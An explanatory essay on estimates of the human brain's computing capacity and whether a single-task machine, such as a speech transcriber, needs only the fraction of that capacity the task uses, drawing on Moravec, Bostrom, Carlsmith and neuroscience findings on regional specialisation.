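# Does a single-purpose computer need as much capacity as a whole brain?

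## The question, and how brain capacity is measured

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) have often relied on comparing computers with the human brain. The forecaster estimates how much computing a brain does, then extrapolates the past growth of computer hardware to find the year in which an affordable machine will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known such forecasts. Both accepted that a fast computer is useless without the right software, and they made further arguments about software, but their forecasts depended heavily on the hardware comparison.

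A whole brain may be too high a standard for many machines. A typist taking dictation also sees the desk, keeps her balance on the chair and plans which train to catch, while a transcription machine only has to transcribe speech. Suppose that transcription took up a hundredth of the brain's computing (the number is invented). A computer used only for transcription might then need only about a hundredth of a brain's capacity, and computers would reach that level years before they matched the whole brain. Whether this reasoning holds, and for which tasks, depends first on what "a brain's capacity" means.

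### Throughput, memory and bandwidth

Capacity can refer to at least three quantities. Throughput is the number of operations a machine carries out per second, memory is the amount of data it can hold, and memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move between memory and processor per second. A machine may have plenty of one and too little of another. For example, a fast processor with too little memory bandwidth can spend most of its time waiting for data.

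Most estimates of the brain's computing capacity cover only throughput. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate and asks only about operations per second. He warns that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers could do what people do.

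The usual unit of throughput is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second, often written FLOPS. A floating-point operation is a step such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction can be any elementary step of a program, including a comparison or a fetch from memory. His figure of 10^8 MIPS for the brain is therefore 10^14 instructions per second.

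No fixed rate converts one unit into the other. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom compared machines rated in both units. The two ratings rose together fairly reliably, but the ratio between them varied by a factor of a hundred or more. Some authors count "calculations" or "synaptic operations" instead, which makes estimates even harder to compare. A tenfold difference between two brain estimates in different units may mean very little.

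The biological units of capacity are neurons and synapses. A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes. The human brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons. A synapse is a junction where a spike from one neuron makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike, and its strength changes with experience. Common estimates put the number of synapses in the human brain between 10^14 and 10^15.

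### Estimates for the whole brain

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by how often signals pass through them. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) assumes 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second through each synapse and 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10^17 operations per second. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Carlsmith quotes, assumes 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections per neuron and one firing per second, which gives 10^15. Nearly all of the hundredfold gap comes from the firing rate. Carlsmith lists a series of such calculations, with results from about 10^12 to 10^17, and thinks that many of them assume too high a firing rate. He also observes that they all depend on the same method being valid. Repeating the calculation does not test whether multiplying synapses by spikes is a sound way to measure the brain's capacity.

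Other authors start with a part of the brain whose work engineers can already reproduce, then scale up to the whole brain. Moravec reached his 10^14 this way, starting from the retina.

*Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the research group AI Impacts (2015, last updated in 2019), collects published figures of all kinds, ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. The lowest is from Ralph Merkle, who also scaled up from the retina, and the highest is from Jack Tuszynski, who treated the protein filaments inside cells as switches that flip within nanoseconds. AI Impacts took these numbers from a table in Sandberg and Bostrom's report without reviewing them, and remarked that some do not look credible. The highest is especially suspect, because Carlsmith gives the figure from the same work by Tuszynski as 10^21, which is ten million times lower. The spread of sixteen orders of magnitude (factors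 of ten) is therefore a poor guide to what the evidence permits.

AI Impacts added its own calculation, based on communication. It estimated how many connections the brain's signals cross per second, then converted that rate to FLOPS using the ratio between the two measures in eight supercomputers. This gave roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS. The group had not investigated whether brains and supercomputers share that ratio, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

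Sandberg and Bostrom asked instead how much computing it would take to run a working copy of a particular brain. The answer depends on how detailed the copy must be, so they listed levels of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of items to track by the operations per item and the time steps per second. Participants in their 2007 workshop thought the necessary level probably lay between the first and last rows below.

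| Level of detail | Items to track | Operations per item | Time steps per second | Throughput (FLOP/s) | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Electrophysiology (electrical state of each piece of each neuron) | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^16 |
| Metabolome (concentrations of small molecules as well) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^18 |

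The entries are rough. Carlsmith points out that the estimate in the first row doesn't match its own factors, which multiply to 10^19. He also suspects that the choice of people at the workshop influenced the poll. Still, the table shows that the disagreement comes mainly from which biological details are assumed to matter, which changes the answer by a factor of ten million.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part, deriving an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and reasoning from communication within the brain. He gave the most weight to the first. On that basis he found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. These estimates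 are his personal judgments. He describes his training as philosophical and asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers.

He defined "enough" as a number of FLOP/s that would let a computer perform any task a brain can, one at a time. That number is an upper limit on what a single-purpose machine needs for any of those tasks, including transcription, but it does not measure how far below the limit transcription falls.

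### Emulating a brain and matching its performance

Much of the gap between 10^15 and 10^25 reflects a difference in aim. An emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom use the term, reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at some level of detail, and its behaviour follows from them. A system that matches a brain's performance only has to produce equally good outputs from the same inputs, by any method.

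Emulation needs more computing capacity of the two because it is designed to work without an understanding of what the brain's circuits do. Its builders need only a map of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes. Because they don't know what any given circuit is for, they cannot leave anything out. The computer has to update every compartment ten thousand times a second, including those that maintain posture while the emulated typist listens. Someone who knew what the circuits do could replace whole groups of neurons with a shorter calculation.

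Arithmetic is an extreme case because brains are unusually bad at it. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, which reprints a passage from J. Storrs Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI*, rates a person with pencil and paper at about 10^-2 operations per second. An emulation of that person running at 10^18 FLOP/s would therefore use around 10^20 operations for each sum, while a pocket calculator uses a handful. Savings in vision or speech are unlikely to be this large.

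If an emulation at a given level works, the computing capacity it uses is an upper limit on the capacity needed to match the brain, because running the emulation is one way to match it. Carlsmith compares this kind of evidence to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge but little about how few would do.

Moravec's estimate implies only about 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, which assumes that programmers can replace modules of about 1,000 neurons with something that needs less computation. Bostrom worried that they may learn to do this only after somebody has built a complete system without such shortcuts. This worry applies less to a narrow task than to a whole mind, because engineers can test a shortcut for a narrow task directly against the results they want.

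### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not narrowed the range. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues revisited the subject in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom. They called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", still because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They worked through two deliberately simple cases, one with the simplest spiking neurons and one with five-compartment neurons. By their estimates, a fly's brain could run on a single modern graphics processor (GPU), a mouse's would need a small cluster, and a human's would need a very large one. They cite a human-scale model from 2024 that used 14,000 GPUs. Neither case includes the long-term changes in synapses that would let an emulation form new memories.

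Zanichelli and colleagues also show that the throughput required for the same brain depends heavily on programming. Software that computes only when a spike arrives, instead of updating everything at fixed intervals, could reduce it by roughly a factor of 100 or more, though the reduction is smaller in dense networks that fire often.

Two preprints each settle on a single number. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate 6.24 × 10^18 FLOPS and about as many bytes of memory. The precision is misleading, because they extrapolate from simulations of very small networks, some with only five or ten neurons. They support the result by calculating that the brain would then run at up to 79% of the energy efficiency that physics allows, which is hard to reconcile with an older estimate, quoted by Carlsmith, that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8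 times the theoretical minimum of energy. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second and adopts 10^16 as a "deliberately rough yardstick". It takes that range from publications of 2008 and 2021, so its agreement with the upper part of Carlsmith's range isn't new evidence. It also says that counting the slower chemical signals and the processing inside dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals) would raise the figure by orders of magnitude.

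For a machine that only has to perform tasks, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s remains the most useful range. It comes from the most thorough examination of how much capacity such a machine needs, and the higher recent figures either concern emulation or rest on little evidence.

### Human speed, any speed, and learning

Throughput measures speed. Operations per second are the right measure if the transcription machine has to caption a live broadcast, because it must keep up with the speaker. But if a court wants a transcript by next week, a machine with a hundredth of the throughput can do the same work by taking a hundred times as long, provided it has room for the program and the data.

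In an extreme example from 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, about the size of a human brain, on 27 ordinary processors, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Simulating one second of the network's activity took 50 days. He could not store so many connections, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them. That method would not work for a copy of a real brain, which has its own specific connections. He showed that a small computer can step through a network of that size, though the network did not do anything that a brain does.

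Learning a task requires separate computation, normally far more than performing the task once, and is measured as a total number of operations rather than a rate. The whole-brain figures don't include it. An emulation would start from a brain that has already learned, although Zanichelli and colleagues note that fitting such a model to measurements also takes substantial computation, which they could not reliably estimate.

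### Why a lower requirement matters to forecasters

If hardware improves at a steady rate, a machine that needs less capacity can be built sooner. Bostrom assumed that throughput doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate of the human level, 10^14 operations per second, between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's own upper estimate, 10^17, between 2015 and 2024. Each tenfold reduction in the capacity needed brings the date forward by three to five years. The imaginary transcription machine, which needs a hundredth of a brain's capacity, would therefore arrive about seven to ten years before a machine with the capacity of a whole brain.

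Carlsmith's plausible range covers four factors of ten, or 13 to 20 years on the same assumptions, which is more than the transcription machine gains. Uncertainty about hardware trends adds further error. Sandberg and Bostrom's projections imply that a project with a billion dollars could buy 10^18 FLOPS in about 2008 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in about 2023 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The later date was close. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the supercomputer El Capitan, at more than 1.5 × 10^18 FLOPS in 2024, and a typical price of $600 million for such machines. The claim that a narrow task needs less capacity than a brain is therefore easier to defend than an estimate of when computers will have enough capacity for it.

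Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical throughput of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, at over 10^20 FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, or about 10^15 per GPU. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a single GPU already has the theoretical throughput of a brain, and a smaller requirement for a single-purpose computer mostly affects how cheap a device can do the job. If matching the brain's performance on a task instead took the 10^22 FLOP/s of the electrophysiological level, a computer that needed only a hundredth of that would still require all 100,000 GPUs.

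## How a computer can put all its capacity into one task

The claim that a transcription machine could manage with a hundredth of a brain's throughput depends on assumptions about how brains and computers divide up their work. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Different regions of the brain do different jobs, so a single task uses only part of the brain's throughput.
2. A brain cannot freely reassign a region to another job. The typist cannot lend her visual cortex (the part of the brain's surface that processes sight) to her hearing when the dictation speeds up.
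3. A computer can reassign its hardware. The circuits that add numbers for a speech program at one moment can add numbers for a chess program at the next.
4. Therefore a machine for one task has to match only the throughput that the brain spends on that task.

*Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, in The New York Times, points out that virtually everything a person does engages many parts of the brain, so the first premise does not mean that only one region is active during a task. The relevant share is the sum of what all those parts contribute to the task, and the shares for different tasks can overlap.

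The second premise explains why the rest of the brain doesn't count. If the typist could turn her whole brain over to dictation, a machine would have to match all of it to match her skill. Arithmetic shows how far people are from being able to do this. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rated the brain at 100 million MIPS but put a person's general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. Someone doing long division can therefore direct almost none of her brain's computing capacity at the sum.

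### The formula and its break-even point

Two numbers turn the argument into an estimate. The task fraction, f, is the share of the brain's throughput that the task uses. The overhead factor, e, is the throughput a machine needs for the task, divided by the brain throughput that the task uses. Then

required throughput = f × e × brain throughput.

The machine needs less throughput than a whole brain only if f × e is below 1, which means the overhead e must be below 1/f. For a task that uses a hundredth of the brain, e must be below 100. If e is 30, the machine needs 1/100 × 30 = 0.3 of a brain's throughput. If e is 300, it needs three brains' worth, even though the task is narrow.

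On Bostrom's assumptions about hardware, the transcription machine had a lead of seven to ten years over the date when computers reach the throughput of a brain. An overhead of 30 cancels five to seven of those years, leaving a lead of roughly two years.

The transcription machine can also be compared with a machine that does everything a brain does, which would have an overhead of its own. If that overhead were also 30, the complete machine would need 30 brains' worth of throughput and the transcription machine 0.3, so the transcription machine would keep its full hundredfold advantage. A large e therefore matters little when forecasting whether narrow machines will come before general ones, provided that it is not much larger for the narrow task than for the rest.

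Several different factors affect e, including how closely the machine copies the brain's way of working. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares a laptop that multiplies two numbers directly with one that gets the same answer orders of magnitude more slowly by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor.

He gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its behaviour perfectly in software struggled to do so at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, whose clock runs 1,000 times as fast. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz computers, only about eight times as fast as the console, using less accurate emulators that needed patches for particular games. Clock speed is only a crude measure of throughput, so these ratios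 are rough. With f at 1/100, a single-purpose computer would keep its advantage with an overhead of eight but lose it with an overhead of 1,000.

Byrnes uses this reasoning to divide estimates based on simulating neurons by about 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify the size of the reduction. A good algorithm can bring e below 1, as it does in arithmetic. Finding out how far it can lower e for speech or vision requires measurement.

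The hardware also contributes to e. Byrnes compares the brain with a gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090, which can perform 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that such a card comes near its rated speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are large grids of mostly nonzero numbers. Signals in the brain are sparse because few neurons fire at any moment. A program that processed these signals one at a time would leave much of the card idle, and its e would have to include the wasted throughput.

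Some of these overheads are easy to count twice. For example, e should include the overhead of turning synaptic signals into arithmetic if the brain's throughput is a raw count of those signals, but not if it is Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, which is already in machine operations.

### Time-sharing, step by step

A processor has far fewer working parts than a brain, and it can do the work of many neurons only by using the same parts repeatedly, which computer scientists call time-sharing. If each neuron in a region of 10^8 neurons, about a thousandth of the brain, has 10^4 synapses and fires once per second, the region produces 10^8 × 10^4 × 1 = 10^12 synaptic events per second.

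In living tissue every one of the region's 10^12 synapses is a separate physical object, which in this example acts once a second and waits the rest of the time. It cannot help its neighbours while it waits. A processor simulating the region keeps a record of every neuron and connection in memory, and proceeds roughly like this:

1. It finds a neuron that has just fired and looks up the first neuron on the receiving end.
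2. It fetches the strength of that connection and adds it to a running total for the receiving neuron.
3. It stores the new total and does the same for the other 9,999 connections.
4. It moves on to the next neuron that fired at the same moment, and uses the same adding circuit for that neuron's connections.
5. When it has dealt with all of them, it marks every neuron whose total has passed a threshold as the next to fire, and moves the simulated clock forward.

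Suppose that each event takes one operation. This assumption favors the computer, which must also fetch and store data, but Anders Sandberg called one instruction per event "not unreasonable on dedicated hardware" in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a collection of replies by Robin Hanson and others. A processor that performs 10^9 operations per second then needs 1,000 seconds to work through one second of the region's activity.

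With 1,000 such processors, the simulation would run at the speed of the region. Each processor would stand in for 10^5 neurons and their 10^9 synapses, so time-sharing greatly reduces the amount of hardware needed. It does not reduce the number of operations, because the processors together still carry out 10^12 every second, one for each synaptic event. The machine also still has to store all 10^12 connection strengths.

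The low requirement for a narrow task must therefore come from f, or from an algorithm that makes e small. Reusing the circuits makes it practical to meet that requirement with a modest number of parts.

### Dividing the work among processors

Replacing one processor with 1,000 makes the work 1,000 times faster only if the processors seldom have to wait for each other's results. Some waiting is unavoidable, because the program has to finish adding up a neuron's inputs before it can calculate whether the neuron fires, and it needs that result before it can calculate the effects on other neurons. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps in its longest chain in which each step depends on the one before.

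The mathematician Richard Brent showed in the 1970s how much the chain can cost. If a computation has W operations and serial depth D, then p processors need at most

W/p + D

steps. To see why, sort the operations into D layers, so that each one depends only on results from earlier layers. Operations in the same layer can all run at once. A layer with w operations keeps p processors busy for w/p steps, plus at most one more in which some of them have nothing to do. Adding up the layers gives W/p for the work and at most D for the idle steps.

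For one second of the region's activity, W is 10^12. Moravec notes that a neuron can produce up to 1,000 finely timed pulses per second, so suppose that the simulation advances in 1,000 time steps. In each time step, a neuron may have to sum as many as 10^4 inputs. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes about 14 rounds, and comparing the total with the threshold takes one more. The depth is therefore about 1,000 × 15 = 15,000. With 1,000 processors, the bound is 10^9 + 15,000 steps, so the depth adds less than 0.002% to the run time. It would add a significant share only with tens of millions of processors.

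For work organised like a brain's, many slower processors will do as well as a few fast ones. Bostrom relied on this when he argued that many moderately fast processors, suitably connected, would be enough for brain-like computation.

The bound leaves out the time that processors spend passing data to each other, which can be most of the total time. In the *Peer Commentary*, Moravec described trying in 1992 to run one of his robot programs on a CM-2, a machine with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The program had to keep lining up two grids of data in different ways, and the links were slow. In half a dozen attempts he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, while his desktop computer delivered 20. In the formula's terms, the program had a very high e on that machine.

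### Why the argument does not require a serial computer

People often describe brains as parallel machines and computers as serial ones. In the DNA Learning Center's *Brain as Parallel Processor*, the neuroscientist Earl Miller explains that a brain carries out many functions at once, while a computer finishes one task before starting the next. He says this is why brains recognise objects so quickly. The contrast might seem to suggest that a computer can concentrate on one task because it does one thing at a time.

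That conclusion is wrong about what lets a computer put all its capacity into one task. The third premise requires hardware that can change jobs, and parallel chips can do that as well as serial ones. A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units working side by side, and in that respect it is more like a brain than like Miller's computer. Yet its owner can use all of them to draw a game and, a moment later, to transcribe speech, because each unit performs whatever operation the current program specifies. A serial machine with its wiring fixed for chess could not take dictation, however fast it ran.

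At one operation per event, the example region would use just over one per cent of the throughput of Byrnes's graphics card. If the sparse signals slowed the card to a hundredth of its rated speed (a figure chosen only for illustration), the region would need slightly more than the whole card. In either case, the card's parallel design does not prevent it from using all its capacity for the region.

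Serial speed also lets a computer use methods that a brain cannot. In a reply to Sandberg, Moravec wrote that the brain is "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", while robots have fast serial processors and can use other solutions. A calculation that needs a million steps, each depending on the last, is impractically slow for neurons that fire at most 1,000 times a second, but takes a processor about a millisecond. Where such a method exists for a task, it may lower e. The argument from specialised regions does not depend on such methods.

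### General machines and specialised thinkers

A single-task machine can be an ordinary computer running one program or a device whose circuits do only that task. The third premise is unnecessary for the second kind, because its builders leave out the hardware for other jobs. Moravec compared the two in the caption to a chart that rates animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer able to mimic them.

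A general-purpose computer, he wrote, can imitate anything else with the same rating. A machine of 100 million MIPS could be programmed to think like a person or to behave like any other computer of similar size. People and animals can't imitate computers in the same way, because they are specialised thinkers. Chess machines with purpose-built chips fall in between. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had thousands of times more power for chess moves than for anything else.

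In a caption in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of a chapter from his book *Robot*, Moravec estimates that a general machine may use ten times the resources of one specialised for the task. The journal article has "ten or more times". He does not derive the figure, and "resources" could mean chip area or money as well as throughput, so it is best read as a rule of thumb. His figure of 100 million MIPS is the rating of a general-purpose computer, so it already includes the extra resources that generality requires. On his numbers, a purpose-built device could do the transcription machine's work with about a tenth of the resources that the general computer needs.

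However, the owner of a general machine can reprogram it when the task changes, while the owner of a specialised one has to replace it. Specialised hardware also loses its advantage as general-purpose computers improve. Moravec recalled that robotics groups had spent decades trying to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. It always took about five years to get the machines and their software working well enough to use, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power more cheaply. By his figures, computer power doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, so it grew tenfold in five years, just enough to cancel a tenfold advantage.

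Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also replied to the article, thought the rule might not always hold. He pointed to chips whose logic circuits can be rewired by software, and guessed that one costing $20 could evaluate chess positions as Deep Blue's special chips did. A desktop computer with 256 of them, for less than $6,000, might then match Deep Blue, and its owner could reprogram the chips for other work. Clemmensen concluded that the hardware for human-level AI already existed and that the rest was "merely" programming. Even if his guess about chess was right, this conclusion goes too far, because Deep Blue got its high rating from the ease with which small circuits can carry out the rules of chess. The reprogrammable chips would reach the same rating on another task only if that task suited small circuits equally well.

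Moravec agreed that special hardware is sometimes worthwhile, but thought its advantage might not last. Modems, for example, needed special chips until ordinary processors became fast enough to do the work in software. Clemmensen replied that the makers of special hardware then move on to harder jobs, such as faster network connections, and described the process as an oscillation. The value of e in the formula for a given task therefore changes over time, and depends on whether enough buyers want that task done to justify a chip.

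### Earlier versions of the argument

The separate parts of the argument are old. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a machine answering questions tries to pass for a person. He estimated the brain's storage capacity at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits and favoured the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking, and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 digits, "at any rate against a blind man". This is recognisably the first premise, applied to a narrow task chosen to leave out sight, but it concerns memory rather than throughput.

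Turing made a separate argument about speed. He said that the parts of a modern machine that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells, which gave a "margin of safety" to cover various losses of speed. He did not multiply the two factors together, and the margin is smaller than it sounds. If one part could do a nerve cell's work a thousand times faster, it could replace a thousand cells, but a region of 10^8 neurons would still require 100,000 such parts.

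Others at the time apparently found the numbers discouraging. In an email to a discussion list, *Re: Moravec Interviewed by BBC*, Clements (2000) recalled that people in the 1950s thought it unreasonable to expect a computer built from millions of vacuum tubes to rival the brain, even if only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons were needed. He was writing half a century later and named nobody, so this is weak evidence of what people argued then. It suggests that the idea of needing only a fraction of the neurons was familiar but did not by itself make people optimistic.

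Moravec first made his case for the importance of hardware in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is probably by the computer scientist John McCarthy, since the file comes from his directory. It rejected the premise that a lack of capacity was holding AI back. It argued that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough, and that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the processing power of the day, which was a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. On this view, e could be tiny for every task, and the size of f would hardly matter.

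In the 1998 article, Moravec forecast that narrow machines would come first. He pictured human abilities as a landscape and computer power as rising water, which had already covered arithmetic and rote memory, had reached chess and theorem proving, and would cover movement and social skills last. Tasks lie low in this landscape if they mattered little to our ancestors' survival, so that brains do them badly. His argument depends on the brain being inefficient at a task, whereas the argument in the premises, from specialised regions, would apply even to tasks the brain does superbly.

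None of the published replies to the article stated the argument outright either. Hanson asked why anyone should expect progress to follow processing speed in fields where researchers believed that programs lacked knowledge. If he was right about those fields, a low requirement for throughput would not bring their machines any sooner. Moravec answered by accusing the early AI researchers of trying to skim off "the conscious surface of human thought", when most of what makes people competent is unconscious and needs a great deal of computing. This makes it risky to guess f by introspection, because the typist notices very little of what her brain does to separate one word from the next.

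Two recent remarks come closer, and they imply very different values of f. Byrnes considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thinks that leaving out irrelevant processing, such as the sense of smell, would save "a factor of 2 or something". He expects a design better suited to science to save more, but is uncertain how much. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested in 2018 that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might conceivably outcompete people at both. Such a system would be fully single-purpose, with all of its small capacity directed at one kind of work. Christiano said only that nobody could yet rule this out, and he did not estimate how much of a human scientist's brain is used for science.

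## How much of the brain one task uses

If Byrnes is right that leaving out irrelevant processing saves a factor of about two, a machine for science needs around half a brain's throughput. If an intelligence like Christiano's crow could do the work, the machine needs far less. Neuroscientists cannot measure the task fraction f directly from a brain scan, but their findings do limit it, at least for simpler tasks. The limits depend on whether one measures tissue or counts neurons, because a region can contain most of the brain's tissue but few of its neurons.

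### Mass, neurons and energy

Nearly all of the human brain's neurons are in two folded sheets. The cerebral cortex covers the two hemispheres and handles much of perception, language and planning. The cerebellum, below it at the back, helps coordinate movement. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports cell counts made by turning brain tissue into an even suspension and sampling it. An average adult male brain has 86 billion neurons. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 16 billion neurons, while the cerebellum makes up 10% of the mass and has 69 billion.

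A third way to measure a region's share of the brain is by its energy use. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared glucose use with neuron counts in rodents and primates, and found that a neuron in the cortex uses on average nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. Her averages put the human cortex at about half of the brain's glucose use. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, had estimated 44%. The cerebellum's share in the table below is a rough estimate, also based on Herculano-Houzel's averages.

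| Share of the whole brain | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 82% | 10% |
| Neurons | 19% | 80% |
| Glucose use | 44–51% | about 13% |

Suppose a task uses a tenth of the cortex and nothing else. Its share of the brain, f, is then 8% by mass, 2% by neuron count and 4% to 5% by energy. If the task also uses a tenth of the cerebellum, its share of the neurons rises to 10%, but its share of the energy rises only to about 6%.

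In the formula, f is a share of throughput, and share of energy use is probably the best substitute. Neurons use energy to send and receive signals, which is also what most throughput estimates count. The match is loose because cells also use energy when they are quiet, and researchers disagree about how much. Herculano-Houzel cites work that ties 80% to 90% of the cortex's glucose use to signalling at synapses, whereas Lennie estimates that spikes and their immediate effects account for only 13% of the cortex's energy use. Mass is a poor guide because it includes white matter, the long insulated fibres that connect regions. Lennie puts the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, at 475 grams, well under half of Herculano-Houzel's 1,233 grams for the whole cortex, including white matter.

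Surface area would give yet another value, since the cerebellum has almost 80% as much of it as the neocortex (*The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area of the neocortex*). Even neuron counts are uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with average counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion for the cortex, and in each study some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. An estimate of f is therefore unlikely to be accurate to better than a factor of two.

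### Specialised regions and their sizes

The best-known evidence for specialisation concerns faces. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues described a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen where neurons become more active. Damage in this area can leave a person unable to recognise her family by sight, though she can still read and name objects. A stroke in parts of the left hemisphere can destroy a person's ability to speak or understand speech while leaving much of her reasoning intact.

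Such losses show that the damaged tissue is necessary for one ability and not for others, but they don't show that the rest of the brain is idle while the person uses that ability. Recognising a face, for example, also requires the eyes, the early visual areas and the memory of who the person is, and f has to include all of them. A small lesion that destroys an ability therefore doesn't set an upper limit on f.

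The areas that handle a whole sense are easier to measure. In macaque monkeys, 54% of the cortex takes part in vision, according to *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision*, while 3% is exclusively for hearing and 11% exclusively for touch and other body senses. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because the figure for vision includes areas that also do other work, while the other figures exclude such areas.

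Vision takes up about 20% to 30% of the human cortex, according to *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems*. If these areas use energy at the average rate for the cortex, they account for 9% to 13% of the brain's energy use. They handle all visual tasks, including judging distances, following movement and guiding the hands. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, makes up only 1.5% of the grey matter, according to estimates cited in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*.

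The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues use a short scanning task to find each person's language areas, whose exact position varies. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) combined scans of more than 800 people into a map of where these areas are likely to lie. *The Extended Language Network* searched more widely, using three atlases that divide the cortex into parcels. In the finest atlas, 95 of 380 parcels contained tissue that responded selectively to language, 64 of them in the left hemisphere. In the other two, 20 of 72 and 42 of 96 parcels did.

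The researchers selected the most active 10% of the tissue in each parcel and tested whether that part was selective. The 25% to 44% range is the share of parcels where it was, not the share of the cortex that language takes up. If the parcels were equal in size, the selected tissue in those parcels would cover only 2.5% to 4.4% of the cortex. That lower figure doesn't measure the network's size either, because the researchers chose the 10% in advance.

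Adding the 3% of the cortex that macaques use for hearing to the 2.5% to 4.4% that humans use for language gives 6% to 7% of the cortex, or about 3% of the brain's energy. The invented figure of a hundredth for the transcription machine was therefore reasonable, though perhaps three times too low. This estimate is rough because it mixes two species and leaves out any shared areas that a listener needs.

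### Regions that serve many tasks

Some brain regions become more active during almost any difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues call these regions the multiple-demand system and think they help control attention and thought. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (2020), Assem, Glasser and colleagues compared brain activity in 449 people across three kinds of mental demand and found a core of ten regions in each hemisphere that responded to all three.

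*Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* adds that the atlas has 180 regions per hemisphere, and that another 17 showed the same response more weakly. The core is thus under 6% of the regions, or 15% with the weaker ones included. The core has no sharp boundary, because the shared activity usually extends into neighbouring regions and its exact pattern varies with the kind of demand, according to *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*.

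A machine for a difficult task may therefore need to do the work of these general regions as well as the specialised ones. For a task such as chess, which has no dedicated sense organ, the general regions could make up most of f.

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson goes further and argues that the brain normally reuses its circuits. *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability* describes his massive redeployment hypothesis, which holds that small local circuits each perform one low-level operation and that evolution has combined them in new ways to produce new abilities. The paper compares this to programmers reusing a software component in a later product with a different purpose. It suggests that a shared circuit could help explain why people's mathematical ability correlates with their sense of which finger is which.

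*Allocating structure to function* describes an imaging study by McIntosh and colleagues in which the same two regions, one in the temporal lobe and one in the frontal lobe, supported both identifying faces and paying attention to places. A third region, in the parietal lobe, worked closely with the temporal region during the face task and with the frontal region during the attention task. Another study in the same review found that whether a patch of temporal cortex was selective for faces depended on how active the parietal cortex was. A map that labels each region with one job doesn't show that regions are shared between tasks or that their roles depend on activity elsewhere.

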